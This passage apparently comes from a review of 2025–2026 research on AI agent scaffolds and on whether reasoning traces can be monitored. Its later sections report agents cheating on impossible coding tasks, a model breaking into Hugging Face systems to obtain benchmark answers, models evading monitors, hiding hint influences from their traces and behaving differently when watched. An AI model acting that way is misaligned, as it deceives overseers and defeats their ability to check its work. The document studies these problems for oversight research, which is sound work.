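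With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from a team's good result on a different task.

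Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from psychology for bystanders each leaving it to others to help. Agents that work on one module may never run the finished program on real data, so none of them discovers that it misses patients. An agent that does discover this may ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Another Claude model labelled these behaviours in the transcripts, and the researchers found that they accounted for a substantial part of the gap.

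Developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, because an agent that changes other people's work without permission can also do damage. This caused trouble in these teams because no one's task included the safety of the whole program.

The researchers then tried changes to the team:

| Change | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Partial improvement with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
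| Review of each module, by dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager | Did not close the gap |
| The same reviews with instructions to check overall safety | Did not close the gap |
| Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for overall safety | Did not close the gap |
| Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
| A safety document, written by the manager before dividing the work | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
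| One coder as safety lead, with power to change any file | Effective with three models, uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 |
| The safety document and the safety lead together | Reliably restored single-agent behaviour |

The combination also worked in the runs with the lowest safety scores. Telling one coder that it was responsible worked, but telling all eight did not, which fits the explanation that shared responsibility is easy to leave to others. The lead also had authority to fix problems in any module.

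To check whether the safety wording alone produced the improvement, the researchers also gave a single agent explicit safety instructions and included its results in their target range. They tested only Claude models, on tasks built to force a choice between safety and money, so the size of the gap may differ for other models or tasks. Both remedies are instructions in the manager's prompt, so an operator can try them without access to the weights.

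## 2026: experiments that remove the scaffold and measure what is left

In the autumn of 2026, two research groups tested internalization directly by removing large parts of a scaffold, including its workflows, checks and stored advice, and measuring how well the model still worked. MemAct had already passed a narrower version of this test by tidying its context without reminders. Other researchers compared elaborate scaffolds with minimal ones on the strongest models available.

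### Training a scaffold's habits into a small model

Developers can tune a scaffold to one kind of work, but the model loses the benefit when it runs in a different scaffold. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu et al., 2026) tried to move that benefit into the weights, so that a model would keep it with only a command line.

Recording successful sessions in the specialized scaffold and training on them works badly, because the model learns to call tools that won't be there later. Ye and colleagues used a second agent to translate:

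1. A coding agent running Kimi K3 studies failures on training tasks and builds a specialized scaffold for each domain, with extra tools, written advice, and rules that block or change certain actions.
2. The researchers rewrite this scaffold as guidance for a reviewer. A special tool becomes a description of how to get the same result from the command line.
3. The student, a model with 9 billion weights called Qwen3.5-9B, attempts the tasks with only a command line. Before each step runs, the reviewer (GPT-5.6 Sol) either passes it or replaces it with the smallest correction that follows the guidance.
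4. Only the accepted step goes into the record, which therefore reads as if the student had worked alone.
5. The researchers fine-tune the student on these records and test it without the reviewer or the specialized scaffold.

If the student marks a spreadsheet as finished too early, for example, the reviewer can replace that step with code that checks the work. The reviewer has no access to the correct answers, so it has to gather evidence through actions that the student could have taken.

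The tests covered editing spreadsheets, operating simulated applications, and working out which starting materials would produce a given molecule.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | Applications | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, command line only | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, in Claude Code's scaffold | 31.0 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 15.9 |
| Untrained, specialized scaffold attached | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
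| Trained on each domain, command line only | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| Trained on all three together, command line only | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |

*Percentage of successes, from Ye and colleagues.*

The trained models' 2.6-point lead over the untrained model with its scaffold means little, since each figure comes from a single run on 56 to 100 test items. The rise from 23.3 to 44.3 percent is much larger, and it remained without the scaffold. The trained models also used 27 to 86 percent fewer tokens than the untrained model with the scaffold, which added long instructions and tool descriptions to the context.

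Chemistry was the only domain where training fell short of the scaffold. The chemistry scaffold contained knowledge about reactions and code for generating candidates, while the other two scaffolds mostly prescribed routines, such as inspecting a file before changing it. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a procedure from reviewed examples more easily than it can learn deep subject knowledge.

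They also tried other kinds of training data on the chemistry task. Imitating GPT-5.6 Sol's own attempts left the student at 12 percent. Imitating its attempts inside the specialized scaffold lowered the score to 3 percent, because the student kept calling missing tools until it ran out of turns. When the reviewer had the correct answers but no guidance, it got 98.6 percent of the training tasks right, but the student scored only 15 percent. When the reviewer had guidance but no answers, the reviewed attempts succeeded on 59.4 percent of the training tasks and the student scored 30 percent. The benefit therefore came from corrections that taught the student a procedure it could repeat, and a stronger model as reviewer was not enough on its own.

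### Counting the habits that survived

Ye and colleagues also looked for 28 behaviours that the specialized scaffolds had produced. For each behaviour, they selected the test tasks on which the untrained model showed it with the scaffold and never without it. On average, the trained models showed the behaviour in 82.3 percent of those cases. The trained models inspected the workbook before editing it in all 32 relevant cases, but retrieved every page of a list in only 21 of 53.

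Recovered behaviour is a poor guide to recovered performance. The published recovery rates average about 89 percent for the six chemistry behaviours and 58 percent for the four in the simulated applications. Yet the trained model fell short of the scaffold in chemistry and beat it by more than 10 points in the applications. It must have improved at the applications partly in ways the four behaviours don't capture, and in chemistry it could show the right behaviours without knowing enough about the reactions.

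A reviewer can only rewrite what the student outputs, so it can't fully demonstrate scaffold functions that change what the student sees, such as context management. Ye and colleagues expect models trained this way to still need a minimal scaffold.

### Withdrawing support one layer at a time

Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, published in October, asked how well a model copes as its support shrinks in stages. Their agents answered questions about whole code repositories, which they could search and read but not change. The researchers defined four levels of scaffold, each containing everything in the one before:

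| Level | What the scaffold adds | What the model must judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| H₁, tools | Search and reading tools, with safeguards on running them | |
| H₂, state | Recent history, a progress ledger and detection of repeated actions | What it has established and what is still missing |
| H₃, workflow | A fixed order: locate, read, connect, answer | How to organise the search and when to move on |
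| H₄, verification | Automatic checks on the draft answer and a limited number of repairs | Whether to answer, revise or look further |

In a session recorded at level H₄, the agent may go back to the code because a checker rejected its draft. A model trained on that session by ordinary imitation learns what to do after a rejection, but not how to notice a weak draft by itself.

The researchers therefore collected GPT-5.5 sessions at all four levels and split them into decisions. For each decision, they wrote the judgment that the scaffold had supplied, such as "the evidence is incomplete", into the reasoning that the student had to produce. They trained the student first on H₄ sessions, then added H₃, H₂ and H₁ sessions in turn, mixed with some earlier material. In part of the data, they deleted the scaffold's cues from the input but left the required output unchanged.

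To measure how much a trained model π still depends on support, they define a *harness-dependency gap*:

`HGap(π, i, j) = S(π, H_i) − S(π, H_j)`, where i > j

`S` is the model's score at a given level, out of 100. A positive gap means the model does better with the extra support. For the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, the gap between the full scaffold and tools alone was 66.79 − 59.93, or 6.86 points.

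| Model | Tools only | Full scaffold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights, untrained | 59.93 | 66.79 | +6.86 |
| After H₄ sessions | 71.99 | 75.70 | +3.71 |
| After adding H₃ | 77.41 | 75.66 | −1.75 |
| After adding H₂ | 77.00 | 76.45 | −0.55 |
| After adding H₁ | 76.30 | 74.16 | −2.14 |
| 35 billion weights, untrained | 78.14 | 76.23 | −1.91 |
| After H₄ sessions | 80.60 | 81.15 | +0.55 |
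| After adding H₂ | 81.00 | 80.42 | −0.58 |

*Scores on the SWE-QA benchmark, from Yang and colleagues.*

On SWE-QA, the smaller model ended up scoring slightly higher with tools alone than it had with the full scaffold after the first stage. The first stage raised its tools-only score by about 12 points, and gradually withdrawing the scaffold added about 5. Withdrawal also added about 3 points on a second benchmark, SWE-QA-Pro. The larger model gained only 0.40 points from withdrawal on SWE-QA and 1.36 on SWE-QA-Pro. Before any training, it had already done better on SWE-QA without the scaffold than with it. The last stage, which added tools-only sessions, lowered both models' tools-only scores on both benchmarks.

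A small gap can also be misleading, because a model that fails at every level has no gap. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret the gap together with the scores.

Training on whole sessions instead of individual decisions did much worse. After imitating complete H₄ sessions, the smaller model scored 62.19 with the full scaffold and 16.51 with tools alone, far below its untrained score. Dependence on the scaffold can't be the only cause, because a model that imitated complete tools-only sessions also fell, to 32.45. The two training methods also differed in how much text and how many updates they used.

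The researchers ran each training recipe only once. Later stages had also received more training in total, so the order of withdrawal may matter less than the amount of practice. GPT-5.5 produced the training sessions and graded the answers, so the grades might favour a student that has picked up its style. It graded only the final answers, not whether the agent had found evidence for them. In a separate test of whether the smaller model stopped or continued at the right moments, its score rose from 64.43 to 87.79 out of 100 between the first and last stages. This test measures judgment more directly, but the researchers supplied the reasoning before each choice, so the model made only the last step by itself.

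### Freehand: a shell, a memory and a meter

AI companies ship elaborate scaffolds with their own models. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*, reports that OpenAI's Codex starts a session with about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code with about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools. In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (1 December 2026) replaced all this with about 350 tokens and one tool, a shell for typing commands. They argue that the bitter lesson, which some people in 2023 saw as a threat to readable scaffolds, now applies to scaffolds in general.

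Freehand prescribes no workflow. Zeng and colleagues write that the model sets its own time limit for each command, edits its own context and reads a meter of the resources it has used. In a conventional scaffold, a program would fix the time limits and compact the history at a preset threshold.

Freehand was tested on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in five domains. It beat the model maker's own scaffold in all 11 combinations tested, by an average of 5.1 points and at 49 percent lower cost. It also beat a scaffold that offered only a shell but still fixed the workflow and time limits, which suggests that letting the model decide these for itself mattered as well as the smaller set of tools. With weaker models, the model makers' scaffolds beat Freehand.

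That reversal fits the idea that strong models have learned what the scaffold used to supply. But Zeng and colleagues compared finished models that differ in size and general ability as well as in agentic training, so the result can't show whether that training produced the difference. Freehand also adds information as well as removing parts of the scaffold, because the model can use the meter to plan its spending.

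*The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small test of the same idea at the company Workloft, with eight tasks and two Claude models. Both scaffolds passed every ordinary task, but they differed on a software build that takes 35 seconds. One scaffold cut off every command after 20 seconds, and its agents spent 8 to 10 turns trying to get around the limit and succeeded in one run out of four. When the model could choose the limit, it chose a longer one and succeeded in all four runs. The weaker model, Haiku 5.5, also did better with the minimal scaffold, but eight mostly easy tasks are too few to count against the reversal that Zeng and colleagues found.

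### Small differences in success and large differences in cost

Other researchers kept the model fixed and swapped one ordinary scaffold for another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
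|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Success rates differed by at most 8 points, which is close to what chance could produce with 50 tasks, while tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold. The 40-fold figure probably overstates the real difference. Goose reports only a total token count, which for Qwen works out to fewer than 800 tokens per turn. An agent that sends its whole history to the model at every turn should use far more, so Goose may not count tokens as the others do. Vats and Golev list differences in accounting as a possible cause.

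Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing with both models, so when an agent gives up still depends partly on its scaffold. Agents in Goose often stopped when they were stuck. Those in OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and those in OpenCode tended to run out of time.

The benchmark paper *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a larger test of three open models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 percent of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7 percent, and differences between scaffolds 0.3 percent. One of the scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, gave the models only a shell. Token use again varied more between scaffolds than success did, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in a scaffold called Pi. One model, Inkling, was an exception and scored 5.8 to 7.5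 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found something similar for longer tasks. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. Running GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made no large difference to their time horizons.

A model can get similar scores in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent on CORE-Bench in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so the model must have solved six tasks in each scaffold that it missed in the other. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between runs, which can be considerable for agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also finds that scaffolds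 can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, and recommends testing a model in several scaffolds.

These comparisons are weaker evidence of internalization than they may seem, because two scaffolds can produce equal scores either when the model needs no guidance or when both supply the same guidance. Vats and Golev gave all three of their scaffolds largely the same prompt, including written advice on debugging and testing. The results for shell-only scaffolds are more informative because those scaffolds contain less guidance.

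### Native and generic scaffolds

A company's models might work better in its own scaffold than in someone else's. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (November 2026), the blogger micjm reanalysed data from Ramp, a business software company that had run coding models both in their native scaffolds and in a generic one whose only tool was a shell.

| Model | Intelligence score | Native scaffold (%) | Generic scaffold (%) | Change (points) |
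|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |

The intelligence score is a rating by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Among the 13 models, those with higher intelligence scores tended to lose fewer points in the generic scaffold, but the score explained only about 30 percent of the variation, and the trend just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same intelligence score, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. Something besides general ability matters, perhaps how closely a company trains its models to fit its own tools.

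### What Anthropic removed as its models improved

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar process in the company's own products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it neared the perceived limit of its context window, which Anthropic's engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so they had the scaffold clear the window completely and start a new agent with a handover note. When they ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

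In March 2026, Anthropic published a longer account of a three-agent scaffold for building whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and reported faults. With Opus 4.5, the scaffold cost more than 20 times as much to run as a single agent. Asked to build a program for making retro video games, the single agent produced an editor whose games did not respond to the controls, while the three agents produced one with a playable, though imperfect, game.

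The engineer who built the scaffold then tried to simplify it. After a drastic cut, the results were no longer as good and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so he removed one component at a time. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which could work through a long build without having it divided into features, so he removed that step. He kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. He also kept the evaluator, but had it check the work once at the end instead of after every feature. It still found real problems in the most difficult parts of a build, but only added cost in the parts the model could already do reliably.

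Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of itself. Self-criticism therefore seems to be one of the slower abilities to move from the scaffold into the model. The evidence is largely one engineer's judgment of a few applications, but Anthropic has good commercial reasons to remove any scaffolding it no longer needs.

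### Where scaffolds still add a lot

Specialized scaffolds can still help strong models. Ye and colleagues attached the scaffolds developed for their small student model to GPT-5.6 Sol, without training it. Its chemistry score rose from 50 to 66 percent. It gained one point on spreadsheets and lost 1.8 points in the simulated applications, where it already scored 96.4 percent. The scaffolds helped a lot where they supplied knowledge or checks that the model lacked, but made little difference where they prescribed routines that a strong model already follows.

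Larger effects also appear in long or unfamiliar tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that its scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.0 to 34.3 percent on part of OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer tasks that take people hours. In *Evolving Agents in the Dark* (2026), an agent reviewed its past attempts and rewrote its scaffold without outside grading. One round of this raised success on SWE-Bench Pro from 59 to 78 percent. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) cites a benchmark in which one model scored from 52.4 to 76.2 on the same 106 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

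Extra computation may explain part of such gains. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Within each configuration, scaffolds with higher average scores always cost more to run. Asking an agent to stop and report a difficulty may help simply because it prompts more reasoning. Better performance could also cause the higher cost, because an agent that gets further in a game has more to play.

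However, more scaffolding doesn't always mean more computing. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on practical research questions. On GAIA's second difficulty level, five models took an average of 22.0 actions in a simple loop and 6.4 in a scaffold that made them plan before acting. They also recovered from errors more often in the planning scaffold. Imposing a plan can still change how current models work.

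*What Does Multi-Harness RL Learn?* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of coding agents, most directly challenges the idea that training has replaced the scaffold. As Ye and colleagues summarise it, the test scaffold affected performance more than the training method did. Training with feedback from several scaffolds also failed to improve results in a minimal ReAct scaffold that the model had not trained in.

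This is compatible with the success of *Harness-Zero*, in which Ye and colleagues trained and tested their student in the same minimal scaffold. They showed that the student could do without the specialized scaffold, but not that what it had learned would carry over to a third. A model can learn to make a decision for itself and still make it well only in scaffolds like the one it was trained in.

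### Which parts have moved

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that the first few parts of a scaffold, such as a shell, file access and a page of notes, raise the success rate sharply, and that further work on the scaffold then improves safety and ease of use more than task completion. This would reconcile most of these results. If it is right, gains in the success rate should level off after fewer additions for stronger models, and after more for harder or less familiar tasks.

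| Function | Kind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the order of steps | Decision | Largely the model's in routine coding; imposed workflows still help in some other domains |
| Setting time limits for individual commands | Decision | The model's in Freehand; still preset in many scaffolds |
| Choosing what to keep in context | Decision | The model writes the summary; a program usually sets the moment |
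| Judging whether the work is good enough | Decision | Partly moved; separate checkers still help on the hardest work |
| Shell, files, search and session log | Equipment | Outside the model |
| Budgets, step limits, permissions and credentials | Enforcement | Outside the model |

None of these experiments removed the equipment. Freehand kept its shell, and Yang and colleagues left the search tools in place at every level. Anthropic built its hosted agent service expecting equipment to outlast any particular scaffold. The service keeps the sandbox (an isolated computer where Claude runs code) and a permanent log of the session as separate components, so engineers can replace the program that connects them as models change. The log also preserves events that compaction has dropped from the context window, so an agent can go back to them.

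The researchers who cut guidance furthest still kept external limits on the agent. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a minimal framework that bars outside code from altering the agent's history but lets a program set budgets and limit both the number of steps and how deeply agents can call one another. Yang and colleagues kept token budgets and command-execution safeguards outside the model throughout.

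Anthropic has tightened one form of enforcement because its models improved. Its agents' code used to run in the same container as the passwords and access tokens for outside services, so a malicious instruction on a web page could persuade Claude to read them. Giving each token narrow permissions would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic's engineers thought this relied on assumptions about what Claude could not do with a limited token, and Claude kept getting more capable. They moved the tokens to where the agents' code could not reach them. This protection works whatever the model has learned, unlike the blocking rules that Ye and colleagues turned into a reviewer's warnings and then into habits of the trained student model.

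## 2025 to 2026: whether the reasoning of trained agents can be read

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's safety argument depended on people being able to read an agent's plan and trust that the agent was following it. Trained agents still write a lot before they act, but this text, called the *reasoning trace*, has a different role in the agent than a plan did in 2023.

### A plan passed on by a program and a trace shaped by reward

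In a 2023 scaffold, only stored text connected one model call to the next, so the written plan necessarily affected what the agent did later, even if the plan was foolish or the reasons given for it were misleading. If BabyAGI's task list contained "compare fares for Tuesday" and the user edited it to say Wednesday, the next call would look up Wednesday's fares.

A reasoning model writes its trace and its action in one continuous run. Each token depends on the prompt, the trace so far and the hidden states the model has computed. A detail in the prompt can therefore affect the action without appearing in the trace, and an outcome reward gives the model no credit for mentioning it. Suppose a booking agent tends to pick the first hotel in the search results, then writes a paragraph about the hotel's location. If the bookings score well, training reinforces both the habit and the paragraph.

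The 2023 agents had this weakness too, as Turpin's experiments showed, but their scaffolds split the work into many short calls with readable text between them. A trained model can do much more work before it returns a result.

### Influences missing from the trace

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In the usual test, which resembles Turpin's, researchers add a hint such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is D" to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to D, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. Anthropic researchers ran such tests on reasoning models in 2025. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) summarises their work and Turpin's as showing that models often rely on such cues without mentioning them.

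Training models to reason seems to have reduced unfaithful reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than models without that training. The study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmarks. One sign is when a model answers yes to both "Is A older than B?" and "Is B older than A?", with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

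Researchers can also cut the trace short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. This directly tests whether the output depends on the written reasoning, as it did by design with a 2023 plan. According to *Lie to Me*, the result varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single figure describes how faithful a model is.

### What a reader needs from a trace

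In *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that oversight requires *monitorability* rather than complete faithfulness. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is cheating. The monitor is usually another language model. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the reasoning trace, because a monitor that doesn't know French can't use even a perfectly faithful trace written in French.

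Either of the two properties can be present without the other. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open models. When the models reasoned about security flaws in code, the researchers found internal signals that influenced the output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common answer, even when it was given the correct answer. When the models received a hint from an authority, a monitor could identify which answers had changed, but the researchers could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change in seven analyses of the models' internals.

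### OpenAI's measurements in December 2025

Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

| Kind | Example | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A patient's own guess at the diagnosis appears in the case notes | Signs that the guess influenced the model's diagnosis |
| Process | A physics problem with only three known routes to the answer | Signs that the model took one of them |
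| Outcome | A coding task that is impossible, so passing the tests proves cheating | Signs of the cheating |

A monitor's score is the share of real cases of misbehavior it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 95 percent scores 0.76, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, which makes it useful for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. If 1 percent of attempts involve cheating and a monitor judges 99 percent of both cheating and honest attempts correctly, half of its alarms are false. That lowers its F1 score, a common measure, to 0.66, but the product is still 0.98.

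Hints need a further correction, because the model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model picks D 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent with it. The hint must account for at least this share of the D answers in the second group:

`(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71`

A monitor that attributes 71 percent or more of those answers to the hint gets full marks for catching them. One that attributes half of them to the hint gets 0.5 / 0.71, or about 0.7. The true share may be higher than 71 percent, so the standard is lenient.

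Monitors given only the reasoning trace did much better than monitors given only the agent's actions and final answers, and monitors given everything generally did best. Longer traces were easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues also found that a developer could often replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer and get similar ability with a more informative trace, though this takes more computing power. The tests used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's agents in comparisons with other companies' models.

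Guan and colleagues also followed two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Monitorability rose early in both and then mostly held steady, apart from a marked drop midway through the Codex run. It broadly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning trace. They concluded that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully reduced monitorability at that scale, but stressed that they had only two runs.

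### Why difficult work leaves a record

The best argument that reasoning traces will stay useful is based on how language models compute. A model has a limited number of layers to process each token, so it can carry out only so many successive steps before it has to write something. An ordinary model doing a longer calculation has to write its intermediate results as tokens and read them back. It therefore does part of the work on a hard problem in the text, whether or not training rewards explanation.

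In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from rival AI companies, the UK government and several nonprofits called reasoning traces a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and recommended monitoring traces alongside other methods. METR took a similar view in its August 2025 post *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*.

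If this argument is right, traces should reveal little about choices that take no working out, and the evidence fits. Among OpenAI's outcome tests, Guan and colleagues found clear misses only where the agent lacked a tool or essential information and pretended to have finished, a lie that takes no planning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar pattern from the MonitorBench benchmark, where monitorability was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when it shaped the intermediate steps. A model can follow a simple hint without writing about it, so hint tests probably understate how useful traces are for complicated plans.

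Traces have also helped people reconstruct real events. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a library of AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, wrote that he and the others had relied heavily on the agents' traces, and that reasoning in hidden states would have greatly undermined their work. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from that September, quotes these remarks.

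### Training that reaches the trace

A developer who sees bad intentions in a trace may want to penalise them, but the penalty could remove the evidence and leave the behaviour. Guan and colleagues credit earlier OpenAI work by Baker and others with showing that monitors could catch reward hacking by reading traces during training. They rewarded two small reasoning models for being less informative, using a method similar to one from that work.

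The first model earned reward when its trace made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply. Its traces became much shorter, and some later consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". The second model lost reward for mentioning three specific topics, one of which was reward hacking, and its monitorability fell slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations. Guan and colleagues suspect that the effect was small because those topics rarely came up in training. The experiment offers some reassurance that penalising a few topics need not make a model's reasoning harder to monitor in general, but it also means that a developer could miss the damage by testing the wrong behaviour.

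Developers can apply such pressure by accident. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally graded traces while training some of its models, and concluded that this had probably had little effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic has also disclosed accidental pressure on its models' traces.

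Developers can also affect a trace without grading it, because rewarding what a model writes in its final answer can change how it writes beforehand. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in remarks quoted in the same commentary that agents make this harder to avoid. An agent's reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, other agents and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate them from the text they want to leave alone. The change from answering questions to acting as an agent may therefore make it harder to protect the trace from the effects of training.

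### GPT-6 Astra and the decline of 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that cannot shape its reasoning trace on request probably can't easily shape it to mislead a reader either. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that models were gaining this control. OpenAI gave models a problem along with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. In traces of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Control weakened as the reasoning got longer.

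Astra also relies less on a written reasoning trace. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics competition problems and allowed no written working. It rated difficulty by how long a strong student would need, and recorded the level at which a model solved half the problems. The system card gives 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a warning that leaked problems may have inflated Astra's figure. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's December report puts Astra at about 40 minutes and every model it had tested before at about 6 or less. Astra may now leave no trace when it solves problems that forced earlier models to write out their working.

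Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's ordinary monitorability tests, where nobody asked the model to hide anything. Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some of them empty. When OpenAI compared traces of equal, longer length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests but remained in two. One of those two was the medical test described above, in which the patient's own opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses while the trace gave a rationale that appeared independent of it. This is the effect Turpin found in 2023, though Astra is far more capable by other measures. Astra's final answers did cite the patient's opinion more often than Sol's, so in this test they were more informative to a monitor.

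When Astra got round the rules of an impossible coding task, its trace often described the workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol's had more openly called it bypassing the constraint. AISI found Astra's reasoning more compressed than its predecessors'. It was still generally understandable, but it contained more unclear phrases. There were early signs that it became less legible in later turns of a long task. For agents, those later turns matter most, and AISI had not finished testing legibility there.

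OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors, mainly when instructed to. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. Monitors that read both the trace and the actions remained much more effective than those that read only the trace.

### Reasoning about the test

Trained agents often recognise that someone may be evaluating them. OpenAI uses the word *metagaming* for reasoning in a trace about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. Developers check traces for signs that a model recognised a test, because a good result means less if the model behaved well only for that reason. If a model recognises a test without saying so in its trace, the trace will look the same as that of a model that behaves well everywhere.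 So when traces become harder to monitor, other safety tests that developers interpret using traces also become less reliable.

### Hidden states

Some researchers have built models that do part of their reasoning in hidden states, without putting those steps into words. Such models would remove the reason to expect complex reasoning to leave a written record. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* describes how far monitoring degrades in these models as an open question. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring, among them that traces exist and that complex reasoning needs them. A model that reasons in hidden states can fail this condition even if the text it does produce is honest.

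In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which a model processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. OpenAI disputes that the technique made Astra's thoughts less transparent. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but the company did not intend this. Pachocki said that the computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. That would allow perhaps twice as many hidden steps per token, whereas a trace of 10,000 tokens lets a model build on its own output 10,000 times. On these figures, Astra is far from being able to do all its reasoning without writing it out. Outside researchers worried more that companies would increase the depth if it improved performance.

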